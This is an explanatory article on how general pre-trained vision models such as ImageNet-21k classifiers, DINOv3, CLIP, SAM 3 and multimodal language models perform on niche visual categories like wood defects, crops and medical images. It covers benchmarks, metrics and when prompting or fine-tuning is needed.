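# How general pre-trained vision models transfer to niche visual categories, and when they need prompting or fine-tuning

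## What are general pre-trained vision models, and how are they used without adaptation?

A general pre-trained vision model is a neural network that developers train once on a very large, varied collection of images, and that other people then use for tasks the developers never planned for. This first round of training, called pre-training, sets the network's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that turn pixels into an answer. The training images are mostly labelled photographs or images scraped from the web, and they include many dogs and cars but far fewer weld defects, dental X-rays or rare beetles. A niche category is one that is rare or absent in the training data, or that appears there only under a coarse label. Anyone applying a general model to a niche category has to find out whether it works as it is or needs further training first.

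*A large-scale image dataset of wood surface defects* (Kodytek, Bodzas and Bilik, 2022), for example, describes 20,275 images of sawn timber, taken by a camera mounted over the conveyor of a working sawmill, where boards pass at 9.6 metres per second. A trained person marked more than 43,000 defects and sorted them into ten types. Some have familiar names, such as "crack" and "blue stain", while others are trade terms, such as "live knot", "dead knot", "marrow" and "quartzity". A live knot is the base of a branch still joined to the wood around it, and a dead knot is one that has separated from it (Shah, Saarela and colleagues, 2026, *A comprehensive review of automatic defect detection in wooden surface inspection*).

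A sawmill with no labelled boards might use an off-the-shelf model to look for dead knots. It would leave the model's weights unchanged and give it only an image and perhaps some words, which researchers call zero-shot use. The output depends on how the developers pre-trained the model. It may be a label from a list unrelated to timber, a long vector of numbers, a percentage for each defect name, a set of boxes, or a sentence.

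### Supervised labels and the fixed list

In supervised pre-training, people label every image, and training adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the labels. The usual large public collection is ImageNet-21k. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (Ridnik, Noy and colleagues, 2021) reports that it has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 classes. Its classes are nouns from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific.

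Each image in ImageNet-21k has exactly one label, which is not always the most specific one. Ridnik and colleagues show two pictures of cows, one labelled "cow" and the other "animal". Some classes have between one and ten images, while others have thousands. When Ridnik and colleagues dropped every class with fewer than 500 images, they removed about half the classes but only 13% of the images, which left 12,358,688 images in 11,221 classes. The official Winter 2021 release, used for the models in *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025), has 13,153,500 images in 19,167 classes. Two models described as "ImageNet-21k" can therefore have quite different label lists.

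In a supervised classifier, most of the network turns the image into a vector x of D numbers, called the image's features. The final layer has one row of weights wₖ and one constant bₖ for each class k, and computes the class's score as wₖ·x + bₖ. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The list of classes is fixed when training ends. If it doesn't include "dead knot", the model can't give that answer for any photograph. The list has no built-in "none of these" option either, so the mill gets the listed class with the highest score, perhaps a wooden object or something round and dark. A probability of 90% means that one listed class scored well above the others, which can happen even when every listed class is wrong.

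A general model's list of classes is often shorter than its name suggests. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) studies another niche subject, the figures and objects on ancient coins. Its starting model was pre-trained on ImageNet-21k but came with a final layer for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, a much smaller subset. The researchers replaced that layer with one that had a row for each coin class, and trained only the new layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer (a network that cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence), describes the same replacement. Its new layer is a D × K matrix initialized to zeros, where D is the length of the model's feature vector and K is the number of new classes.

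So an ImageNet-21k model with unchanged weights can give a mill the nearest listed label, which is of little use, and the frozen features, the vector x. The features may well separate dead knots from live ones, but naming the two groups requires a new layer trained on labelled boards.

### Self-supervision, which produces features and no labels

Self-supervised pre-training uses no human labels, and the model learns from a task derived from the images themselves. The best-known models of this kind are Meta's DINO family. For *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion public Instagram images, grouped them by visual similarity, and sampled evenly across the groups so that common subjects would not dominate. This left 1.689 billion images. They added images that resembled those in existing research datasets, along with some of the datasets themselves, including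 ImageNet, but the training objective does not use the datasets' labels.

Training cuts each image into two large crops and eight small ones. Two copies of the network process them: a "student", which learns, and a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, has three parts:

L = L(DINO) + L(iBOT) + 0.1 · L(Koleo)

The DINO term trains the student to match its output for one crop of an image to the teacher's output for another crop of the same image. The iBOT term hides some patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for those patches. The Koleo term spreads the features of different images apart so that they do not all collapse into the same vector. These terms use no text, and training with them should produce similar features for a whole knot and the same knot cut off at the edge.

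Long training caused the features of individual patches to drift towards describing the whole image, which makes small details, such as a thin crack on a long board, harder to find. Siméoni and colleagues countered this with a second phase called Gram anchoring. It compares every patch with every other patch in the image and keeps their similarities close to those from an earlier version of the network. The features themselves can still change as long as these similarities are preserved.

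The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion weights and describes each patch of 16 × 16 pixels with 4,096 numbers. One of the sawmill images, at its full 2,800 × 1,024 pixels, would produce 11,200 of these descriptions. The model has no list of labels. A mill could use the features without further training to find the stored images most similar to a new one, or to flag patches unlike anything on clean boards. The search gives a name only if the stored images are already labeled, and the flag marks a patch as unusual without identifying the defect. Siméoni and colleagues also aligned DINOv3 with text after the main training, and that version accepts class names as CLIP does.

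### Image-text matching and the zero-shot calculation

CLIP, released by OpenAI in 2021, replaced the label list with ordinary language. To train it, Radford, Kim and colleagues collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries and took at most 20,000 pairs per query. The query list started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia.

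CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and both output vectors of the same length. Training takes 32,768 image-text pairs at a time. That makes about 1.07 billion possible combinations of an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are right. The loss raises the cosine similarity of the right combinations and lowers that of the wrong ones. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction: 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle.)

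To classify a new image, the user writes down the candidate names. The text encoder turns each name into a vector and the image encoder turns the image into another. CLIP then takes the cosine similarity cₖ between the image and each name, multiplies it by a scale s, and applies softmax:

pₖ = exp(s·cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(s·cⱼ)

The scale is learned during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. The calculation below uses that cap and invented but plausible similarities for one patch of timber.

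| Text | Cosine similarity | Times 100 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of a dead knot." | 0.28 | 28 | 73% |
| "A photo of a live knot." | 0.27 | 27 | 27% |
| "A photo of a crack." | 0.22 | 22 | 0.2% |

Softmax depends only on the gaps between the scaled scores. Relative to the largest, the three exponentials are 1, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368 and e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, and dividing each by their sum gives the percentages. The raw similarities are close together, but scaling widens the gaps enough to make the result look decisive. If the similarity for "live knot" rises by 0.02, from 0.27 to 0.29, the answer reverses to 73% for the live knot and 27% for the dead one. A slightly different wording or a change in the lighting could plausibly move a similarity that far.

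The percentages also depend a good deal on the scale. At about 14, the value from which CLIP's training started, the same three similarities would give 43.6%, 37.8% and 18.5%. The order is the same, but the highest percentage no longer suggests a confident prediction.

The percentages also depend on the list of names, because CLIP has no fixed list and divides 100% among the names the user typed in for that run. Adding "a photo of clean wood", with a similarity of 0.28, lowers the dead knot from 73% to 42% for the same image. If clean wood is not on the list, every clean board is labeled as a defect.

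Mathematically, this is the same final layer as in a supervised classifier, except that it has no constants bₖ and every vector is scaled to length 1. An ImageNet-21k model learns its rows of weights from labelled images, whereas CLIP's text encoder computes them from the class names at the time of use, so a user can add a class by typing its name.

Category names can be ambiguous. Radford and colleagues note that "crane" may mean a machine or a bird, and "boxer" a dog or an athlete. "Marrow", which most people know as a vegetable or the inside of a bone, has the same problem. The researchers also found that the text paired with a web image is rarely a single word, so they put each name in a sentence, "A photo of a {label}.", and sometimes added the general kind, as in "a type of pet". For many datasets they averaged the text vectors of several such sentences, which requires no extra computation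 once the average is stored.

SigLIP, from Google, keeps the two encoders but changes the loss. It treats each image-text combination as a separate yes-or-no question and passes each score through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its scores for a list of names therefore need not add up to 1, and all of them can be low. Training sets have also grown. Siméoni and colleagues report that SigLIP 2 and Meta's Perception Encoder each trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs, a hundred times as many as CLIP.

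CLIP outputs a single vector for each image, so it can indicate that a board has a crack but not where the crack is. Researchers have built inspection methods on CLIP, such as WinCLIP, which uses CLIP's features to mark abnormal regions as well as abnormal images. But *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026), a review of industrial inspection, cautions that matching images to language does not by itself locate small defects.

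### Detectors and segmenters that take text

A detector draws a box around each object, and a segmenter marks the object's exact pixels. Conventional detectors, such as the widely used YOLO series, are limited to a fixed list of classes, like any supervised classifier. An open-vocabulary detector instead takes the class names as input. Grounding DINO is a common choice. It is named after a detector called DINO, which is unrelated to Meta's self-supervised DINO family.

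Models also differ in how class names are entered. In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) compared several detectors on 100 datasets of unusual subjects. They gave Grounding DINO all of a dataset's class names in one prompt. With OWLv2, another open-vocabulary detector, they ran each name separately and then removed overlapping boxes. Many of the names, such as the acronyms "DIP" and "MCP", were hard for any text encoder to interpret.

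Meta's SAM 3 takes a short phrase typed by the user and outlines every matching object in an image. In *SAM 3*, Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) trained the model on data that include 4 million distinct noun phrases and 52 million high-quality object outlines. The model estimates the probability that the object is present anywhere in the image and, for each candidate region, the probability that the region matches the phrase if the object is present. It multiplies the two to get the region's final score, so a region that matches "dead knot" at 0.9 in an image with a presence score of 0.3 ends up with 0.27. Earlier designs estimated both presence and match from each region separately, although the evidence for presence may lie anywhere in the image.

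A text prompt for SAM 3 has to be a simple noun phrase, such as "thin surface crack". Shah and colleagues suggest richer prompts for wood, such as "a long, narrow resin-filled channel between growth rings", but SAM 3 isn't designed to take that much description. Carion and colleagues suggest pairing SAM 3 with a language model for such requests.

SAM 3 also accepts a box instead of words, or along with them. Someone at the mill can draw a box around one dead knot, and the model then looks for everything like it in the same image. Carion and colleagues recommend this particularly for rare concepts. The model's weights don't change, but the box is a labelled example, so this is no longer strictly zero-shot.

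### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes images and text and answers in text. It is the easiest kind for the mill to use, because staff can type a question. The mill must then match the answer to its own categories, but an answer like "a knot in the wood" doesn't distinguish live knots from dead ones.

Vision-language models also output bounding boxes as text. Robicheaux and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from early 2025 that now have newer versions. They prompted Qwen2.5-VL to locate the named objects and write their coordinates in JSON, a plain-text data format, then used a program to read the coordinates and fix small formatting errors. The models did not reliably give a confidence for each box, so the researchers set every confidence to 1.0, which affects scoring.

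Users could ask the model for one class per request or for all classes at once, which for the timber images would mean either ten requests per board or one. They could also add written instructions like those given to human annotators, or a few example images, without changing the model's weights.

### The four ways to adapt a model

Prompting changes only what the user gives the model at the time of use, which can be text, example images or marks such as a box. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the model's frozen features. Fine-tuning continues the model's training and changes some or all of its weights. A variant called LoRA instead adds small matrices to the weights and trains only those. Domain adaptation fits a model to the kind of images it will be used on, called the target domain, often with unlabelled images from that domain.

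Some papers use "fine-tuning" more loosely, to include linear probing. The coin study calls its procedure fine-tuning, although the step that trains only the new final layer is a linear probe. Robicheaux and colleagues list linear probing among the traditional fine-tuning methods. The parts of the model that were trained and the number of labels used are therefore a safer guide to the method than the paper's term for it.

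### Accuracy, mAP and K-shot

Accuracy is the share of images for which the model's top answer is correct. It can be misleadingly high when some classes are much more common than others. Of the defects that Kodytek and colleagues counted, 21,224 are live knots and 96 are blue stains. A program that answered "live knot" for every defect would have an accuracy of about 48%, even though it couldn't tell any defects apart. Averaging the accuracy of the ten classes instead would give it 10%.

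Detection needs a score that also accounts for position, and the standard one is mean average precision (mAP). It is based on the overlap between a predicted box and the true one, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box of 40 × 40 pixels sits 10 pixels to one side of a true box of the same size, the overlap is 0.6. For boxes of 200 × 200 pixels, the same error leaves an overlap of 0.9. The usual procedure scores a detector at ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and averages the results. The small box counts as correct at three of these thresholds and the large one at nine, so the same position error lowers mAP more for small defects.

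At each threshold, the procedure ranks the boxes for a class by confidence and goes down the list, tracking precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of true objects found so far). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, using the best precision reached at each recall level or higher. Suppose an image has two dead knots and the detector returns three boxes which, from most to least confident, are right, wrong and right. Precision is 1 up to a recall of one half and two thirds after that, so average precision is about 83 out of 100. If the wrong box came first, it would be about 67. mAP is the mean of average precision over all classes. A model that gives every box a confidence of 1.0 provides no ranking, so it can lose points even when its boxes are good.

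Published scores may not be comparable if evaluations use different scoring software or list different class names in the prompt. Robicheaux and colleagues found that Ultralytics reports mAP up to 3.4 points higher than the standard package, pycocotools, for the same model. The list of class names matters more. Some evaluations prompt the model only with the classes present in each image, which removes most opportunities for false alarms. A mill does not know in advance which defects a board has, so a fair test for the mill prompts the model with every class for every image.

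K-shot means adaptation with K labelled examples per class, but what counts as an example varies. In CLIP's experiments, it is an image. In Roboflow100-VL, it is a marked object, so a 10-shot set has ten marked objects per class, and one image may contain several. For each class, Robicheaux and colleagues chose, from random candidate sets, the one with the largest boxes on average, because models tend to learn more from large, unobstructed examples. The sawmill data contain only ten instances of a rare defect, "overgrown", in six images, so a 10-shot experiment would use all ten and leave none for testing.

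## How accurate are unadapted models on niche categories?

In 2025, the best unadapted detector on Roboflow100-VL, the collection of 100 unusual detection datasets, scored 15.7 mAP. Small detectors trained on each dataset's full labels scored up to 59.4. The size of this gap depends a lot on which datasets the test includes. Later studies of species, crops, satellite images and medical scans also found gaps, but the newest general models now outperform specialist models on a few specialist tasks.

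### Roboflow100-VL

Robicheaux and colleagues took the datasets from Roboflow Universe, a public site where users have uploaded more than 500,000 datasets. They ranked the detection datasets by stars, a rough sign of quality, and discarded those with common classes, watermarks, or only one main object per image. They then spent 1,693 hours labelling, reviewing and preparing the rest, which contain 164,149 images, 564 classes and about 1.36 million marked objects.

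Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose datasets whose class names alone are not enough to find the objects. Some names are scientific, such as "steatosis" (a build-up of fat in the liver). Others depend on context, such as "block" and "set" in volleyball, or name a material, such as "soft plastic". They note in an early draft that one dental dataset labels teeth with number codes from an international standard, ISO 3950.

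Grounding DINO scores much higher, 49.2 mAP, on ODinW-13, an older benchmark from the same site with more familiar classes. Differences in scoring explain only part of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.9 on ODinW-13 when the prompt listed only the classes present in each image, and 33.7 when it listed all of them. On Roboflow100-VL, also with all classes listed, it scored at most 13.3.

The table gives the 2025 mAP scores by domain. The trained detector is the medium version of LW-DETR, a small, fast model that learned from each dataset's full training labels.

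| Domain | Datasets | Grounding DINO, zero-shot | Gemini 2.5 Pro, zero-shot | LW-DETR, trained | Grounding DINO as a share of LW-DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora and fauna | 23 | 28.2 | 22.4 | 57.0 | 49% |
| Aerial | 11 | 21.8 | 8.4 | 55.2 | 39% |
| Other | 15 | 18.1 | 17.1 | 59.9 | 30% |
| Sports | 6 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 56.5 | 23% |
| Industrial | 22 | 10.3 | 9.7 | 68.5 | 15% |
| Document | 10 | 7.9 | 13.3 | 59.1 | 13% |
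| Medical | 13 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 52.5 | 4% |
| All | 100 | 15.7 | 13.3 | 59.4 | 26% |

The trained detector scores between 52.5 and 68.5 on every domain, while Grounding DINO's best domain score is 13 times its worst. The domains are therefore about equally easy to learn from labels, and differ mainly in how well general pre-training prepares a model for them. Industrial images, the clearest example, are the easiest domain for the trained detector and one of the hardest for Grounding DINO, so the parts and defects can't be especially hard to see.

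Grounding DINO finds almost nothing in medical images. In the abstract of the final conference version, Robicheaux and colleagues report that it and Qwen2.5-VL score below 2% on "challenging medical imaging datasets". The full table gives a slightly higher average for the medical domain, 2.1, but the difference is too small to matter in practice.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.3 mAP, higher than Detic (9.5), OWLv2 (10.1) and MQ-GLIP (12.0), three of the four open-vocabulary detectors that Robicheaux and colleagues tested. It also beat the fourth, Grounding DINO, on documents and medical images, even though its boxes weren't ranked by confidence, which can lower mAP. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that open-vocabulary detectors consistently outperform multimodal language models, though the conclusion does hold for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which scored 5.4 from class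 names. Another table in the paper lists Gemini at 5.6, but the 13.3 appears twice, once in a comparison of prompts where asking for one class at a time gave 8.6.

### Limits of the benchmark

A typical niche project will probably score above 15.7, especially if its categories have plain, descriptive names, because Robicheaux and colleagues removed datasets with common classes and favoured ambiguous names. It is hard to say how much higher, because the 49.2 on ODinW-13 comes from classes too familiar to be a fair guide.

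Opaque class names are a separate problem. A dentist knows that tooth 36 is the lower left first molar, but a detector can't interpret the number unless it has learned the numbering system, and neither could a person. Low scores on these datasets reflect missing information as well as weak vision, and a better prompt might supply some of that information.

Besides being trained on the categories, the detectors had training images from the same collections as the test images, so they could learn each dataset's cameras, backgrounds and labelling habits, such as whether a cluster of fruit gets one box or several. Some of the 44-point gap comes from conventions that no zero-shot model could predict. The labels come from a site where anyone can upload a dataset. Robicheaux and colleagues inspected all of them, but say that specialised labels, such as medical ones, remain difficult to check.

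Four of the seven authors work at Roboflow, which sells software for labelling images and training vision models, so it benefits if unadapted models score far below trained ones. The other three are at Carnegie Mellon University, and the data and code are public, so anyone can rerun the tests. But because the images are public, developers may have trained newer models on them, which would raise the models' scores without making them better at spotting factory defects that have never been online.

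### Other detection tests

Specialised open-vocabulary detectors have barely improved at detecting niche categories. On a 20-dataset subset, Grounding DINO scored 17.1 mAP in 2025. *DetPO* (March 2026) tested several newer detectors, including SAM 3, and the best of them, LLMDet, scored 17.2. Gemini 3 Pro reached 26.4, but only with prompts optimised for the task.

Aerial images are Grounding DINO's second-best domain on Roboflow100-VL, but it does much worse on *OVEarth-Bench* (July 2026), a benchmark of Earth observation images with a broader range of categories. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 9.2 out of 100. About 35% of its boxes were right, but it found only 5% of the objects. The best model, Rex-Omni, scored 24.5, and the small multimodal language model Qwen3-VL-4B scored 0.2.

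SAM 3 also performs poorly on aerial images. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) prompted it with the 20 class names of DIOR, a remote-sensing dataset, and it scored 16.8 mAP@50. This metric uses only the 0.50 overlap threshold, so it gives higher scores than ordinary mAP. SAM 3 still narrowly outscored the four other detectors in the comparison. The label "aerial" is evidently too broad to predict a model's score, since it covers both large, familiar objects and small ones with technical names.

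The models of 2025 fail almost completely on microscopy. *In-Context Adaptation of VLMs for Few-Shot Cell Detection in Optical Microscopy* (2025) reports that Grounding DINO, given text prompts, had an average F1 of 4 out of 100, and that a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash that reasons before answering got 6.

Waste sorting falls in between. *WasteBench* (November 2026) covers rubbish on conveyor belts, on the ground, in water and seen from the air. The best open-vocabulary detector, OWLv2, averaged 42.4 mAP@50 with labels from level 0 of the benchmark's taxonomy but only 19.3 with labels from level 1, so a project's results can vary greatly with the labels it needs.

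### Classifying food, species and crops

Classification is easier than detection, because the model doesn't have to find the object, and unadapted models have a longer record on it. In 2021 Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with a linear probe on ResNet-50, a standard supervised network, across 27 datasets. CLIP was more accurate on 16 of them. It was more than 20 percentage points better on photographs of food and cars, but more than 10 points worse on flowers and aircraft. It was weak on satellite images and on tumours in lymph-node tissue. People photograph food and cars and name them online all the time, and for such subjects a zero-shot model was already a reasonable choice.

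Model size affects accuracy even on familiar subjects. Radford and colleagues' largest CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet-1k. *Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) reports a retest of ViT-B/32, one of the smaller original CLIP models, in which it scored 64.4%, mislabeling about one image in three.

For species there is now a direct comparison between a CLIP-type model and multimodal language models. Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026), in *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, gave models photographs of animals and a list of 96 species to choose from, so guessing would score about 1%. These are their September 2026 results on clear photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings:

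| Model | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 0.3 billion | 89.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8 billion | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2 billion | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4 billion | 36.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 4 billion | 30.5% |

BioCLIP has CLIP's design, but its developers trained it on images of living things, so it is not a general model. Its lead probably comes more from that training than from the design. In line with this, *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) finds that BiomedCLIP, a biomedical version of CLIP, beats standard CLIP on skin images. Zhou and colleagues did not test a general CLIP model, so their results can't show whether CLIP-type models or multimodal language models are better at identifying species when both have had only general training.

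The comparison also favours BioCLIP in two ways. BioCLIP always picks a species from the list, whereas a language model is marked wrong if it refuses or gives an answer that isn't on the list. Zhou and colleagues also ran the language models in a compressed form that fits on small field computers, but did not compress BioCLIP. These differences are unlikely to explain all of BioCLIP's 33-point lead over Qwen3-VL 8B, which rarely failed to answer.

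Across the tests, the language models named the right species 37–44% of the time and the right order, a much broader group, 77–80% of the time. That may be enough for a project that only has to separate deer from cats, but not for one that has to tell the mule deer from its closest relatives, where accuracy was 3.1%. When Zhou and colleagues removed the list, 5.9–9.6% of the answers were well-formed Latin names of species that don't exist.

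The broadest evidence is on crops. *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets* (Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025, updated in 2026 with newer models) tests eight multimodal language models with downloadable weights, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Its 220 classification datasets cover diseases, pests, species and ripeness. For comparison, it also trains YOLO11, a small conventional vision model, on only ten labelled images per class.

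The best multimodal scores were 54.9% on multiple-choice questions and 35.6% on open-ended ones, compared with 77.3% for YOLO11. On detection, the best multimodal model scored 24.7% and YOLO11 scored 37.5%, counting a box as correct if it had the right label and overlapped the true box by at least half. YOLO11 had the advantage of using each dataset's class list, which the other models were not given in the open-ended test. But they also scored lower than YOLO11 in the multiple-choice test, where they had only a few options to choose from.

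Most people ask a chatbot what is wrong with a plant without giving it a list of diseases, so the open-ended score is more realistic. Every model scored 12 to 28 points lower without the list. Picking a name at random from the dataset's class list would have scored 20.8%, which is higher than the weakest model's 14.4% and not far below several others.

Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that models often choose a listed class when the correct one is missing. Ranario and colleagues left the correct class out of 30% of their questions and made "None of the above" the right answer. When the remaining options were other classes from the same dataset, models chose one of them 32–60% of the time. A grower whose crop has a disease that isn't on the list would often get a wrong diagnosis.

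Species identification was the hardest open-ended task for the multimodal models, which averaged 14.6%, but the easiest for YOLO11, at 79.5%. The images evidently contain enough information to tell the species apart, but the multimodal models fail when they have to name them. *Vision-language models see more about agriculture than they report* (2026) supports this reading by showing that linear probes can separate agricultural classes using such models' internal features.

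### The newest general models

None of the scores for crops or species come from the strongest commercial models, which are now much better at finding objects. On Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark*, GPT-6.1 Terra scored 84.7% mAP@50 in October 2026, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.1% with more reasoning. These scores can't be compared with the 15.7 on Roboflow100-VL because the benchmark is different and the metric is more lenient, but they show that drawing accurate boxes is no longer a general weakness of multimodal language models.

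In September 2026, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues) compared six such models with specialists on 55 benchmarks. The table gives some results for three of the models. Each row uses a different metric, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects in crowded scenes | 89.1 | 31.1 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
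| Structures in 3D medical scans | 73.9 | 38.0 | 24.4 | 59.4 |
| Findings in chest X-rays | 61.5 | 35.9 | 35.0 | 81.8 |
| Described objects in aerial images | 26.4 | 16.8 | 11.2 | 75.5 |
| Cell nuclei and tissue in pathology slides | 23.8 | 22.1 | 14.1 | 57.1 |

GPT-6 Astra beats the specialist on everyday objects and on 3D scans, where it can, for example, locate the pancreas in an abdominal CT scan. Its score is less than half the specialist's on pathology and about a third of the specialist's on aerial images. Human experts score 82.0 on the pathology task. In individual pathology images, Rasheed and colleagues saw that models could often locate and outline a nucleus but not identify its type.

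The differences between general models are also large. Claude Fable 5 is close to GPT-6 Astra on pathology but far behind it on crowded scenes, so knowing only that a model is a "frontier model" isn't enough to predict its results. General models look better on language-heavy tasks. On medical questions with images, GPT-6 Astra scored 86.0, above the best earlier general model at 81.5. These questions test medical knowledge and reasoning as well as vision, so a good score is weak evidence that a model can recognise a rare cell.

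In video, models must locate events in time as well as space. *AnyGroundBench* (Otsubo, Fujii et al., 2026) tested 23 models on 2,042 videos of animals, industrial work, sports, surgery and public security. Given a query describing an event, such as a mouse scratching itself, the model must identify when the event starts and ends and draw a box around the right object throughout. The main score is the percentage of queries for which the predicted track overlaps the true one by at least 0.3 across space and time combined.

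The best zero-shot scores in 2026 were 28.4 in public security (Gemini 3.8 Flash), 25.9 in surgery and 19.1 for animals (both GPT-6 Astra), and 10.7 in industry and 6.1 in sports (both GPT-5.6 Sol). Most of the open-weight models scored below 1 except on the animal videos. When Otsubo and colleagues gave the models the correct time span and asked only for the boxes, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 97.5% of the animal queries and 61.7% of the surgical ones, compared with 7.6% and 0% for the much older GPT-4o. The leading models have become much better at finding the object, but they still struggle to find the moment and the object together. Otsubo and colleagues did not include everyday videos or specialist models trained on each field, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from the subjects being niche.

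The latest medical results are better than the pathology scores would suggest, but the models had additional tools. *CHD-Bench* (November 2026) tested models on classifying congenital heart disease from medical scans. Gemini 4 Argon averaged 0.56 on macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for each class, with a maximum of 1), and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.49. Gemini outscored several medical vision-language models and a conventional trained classifier, but it used software for examining the scans, which it called about 60 times per case, and outlines of the anatomy drawn by another model. The competing medical models had no such tools, so the result reflects the whole system more than Gemini's unaided vision.

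A model's correct answer about a medical image may not depend on the lesion. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) compared models' answers on original images and on copies with the lesions edited out. The tests ran in October and November 2026 and included Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Answers persisted after the lesions were removed. A model can answer correctly by relying on the rest of the image or on which answers are common, and a test set in which every image has a lesion would not reveal this.

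## Why do models fail on categories that were rare in their training data?

Unadapted models score low on niche categories for three main reasons. The training data may contain few or no images of the category. It may contain plenty of images, but under a label too broad to separate the category from similar ones. Or the model may detect the visual difference but fail to connect it to the name in the prompt. A better name is easy to try, but it can fix only the third problem. The first two require additional images or more specific labels.

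### Categories that ImageNet-21k lacks or barely covers

ImageNet-21k's classes are WordNet nouns, so a category without an English noun has no class of its own. This excludes the number codes that dentists use for teeth and sawmill terms such as "quartzity". Many inspection categories are also conditions of an object rather than kinds of object. A list of nouns may include pipes and boards, but an inspector has to tell a sound weld from a cracked one.

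The training images may show rare categories by accident, as photographs of wooden tables often show knots. But supervised training only adjusts the network to predict the labels, and no label depends on whether a knot is live or dead.

Other categories have a class but very few images. Ridnik and colleagues dropped classes with fewer than 500 images from their cleaned version because a network can't learn them efficiently and they may make pre-training worse overall. The dropped classes averaged about 173 images each, compared with about 1,100 for the classes they kept.

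### Labels that are too coarse

WordNet links each noun to a broader one, so a cow is also a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. Ridnik and colleagues used these links to sort the classes of the cleaned collection into 11 levels. "Animal", "plant" and "artifact" are at level 0, and "whitetip shark" and "grey kingbird" are at level 6. Most classes belong to the more general levels. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) points out that WordNet mixes formal biological ranks with everyday groupings for living things, so two classes at the same level may differ a lot in how specific they are.

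A coarse label can lower a model's score for a correct, more informative class. Suppose a network is given an image of a cow and assigns a probability of 60% to "cow" and 30% to "animal", but the image's only label is "animal". With the usual loss, the gradient for each class's score is proportional to its predicted probability minus its target. This is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 for "cow" and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for "animal". Training moves each score in the direction opposite to its gradient, so it raises the score for "animal" and lowers the score for "cow".

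Coarse labels cause a different problem. If every image of a knot were labelled only "knot", the loss would be the same whether or not the network's features separated live knots from dead ones. The features might still separate them, because colour and texture help with many other classes.

Ridnik and colleagues changed the loss to handle the inconsistent labels. The new loss applies a separate softmax at each of the 11 levels and trains only the levels for which an image has a label. An image labelled "cow" trains levels 0 to 4, while one labelled "animal" trains only level 0, so the network is no longer penalised for recognising a cow in it. Models pre-trained this way did consistently better on later tasks than models pre-trained with single labels.

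Another option is to replace the coarse labels. *Scaling Up Deep Clustering Methods Beyond ImageNet-1K* (2024) describes using a CLIP model to choose a new label from the WordNet tree when an image's label has more specific classes below it. This helps with cows, but it can't produce a label that WordNet lacks, and it probably works worst where CLIP is weak.

### Counting concepts in web data

Image-text collections have no list of classes, so it is harder to find out how often a category appears. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) estimated how often 4,029 concepts appear in five collections. The largest, LAION-400M, has about 400 million image-text pairs scraped from the web. The concepts came from 27 test datasets: 17 for classification, two for matching images with captions, and eight for generating images from text. Most are class names,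 such as "goldfish", or nouns from captions.

The study counted an image-caption pair for a concept only if the concept appeared in both the caption and the image. To search the captions, it reduced each word to its dictionary form and built an index of the captions containing that word. For a name of several words, such as "tropical kingbird", a caption had to contain all of them. To search the images, it used RAM++, a model that tags an image with every concept it detects.

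The caption and the image had no concept in common in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a smaller collection from the photo site Flickr. RAM++ is itself a general vision model, so it may miss the rarest categories. But the main result also held when Udandarao and colleagues counted concepts using only the captions or only the images.

They then compared the counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 image generators. For the CLIP models, zero-shot accuracy rose in a straight line as the count rose on a logarithmic scale. If n is the number of training images that show a concept, then approximately:

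accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(n)

Here b is the number of percentage points gained from a tenfold increase in images. It varies between models and tasks. The table uses invented values of 10 for b and 30% for the starting accuracy.

| Training images of the category | Accuracy | Images added for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | – |
| 1,000 | 40% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 90,000 |

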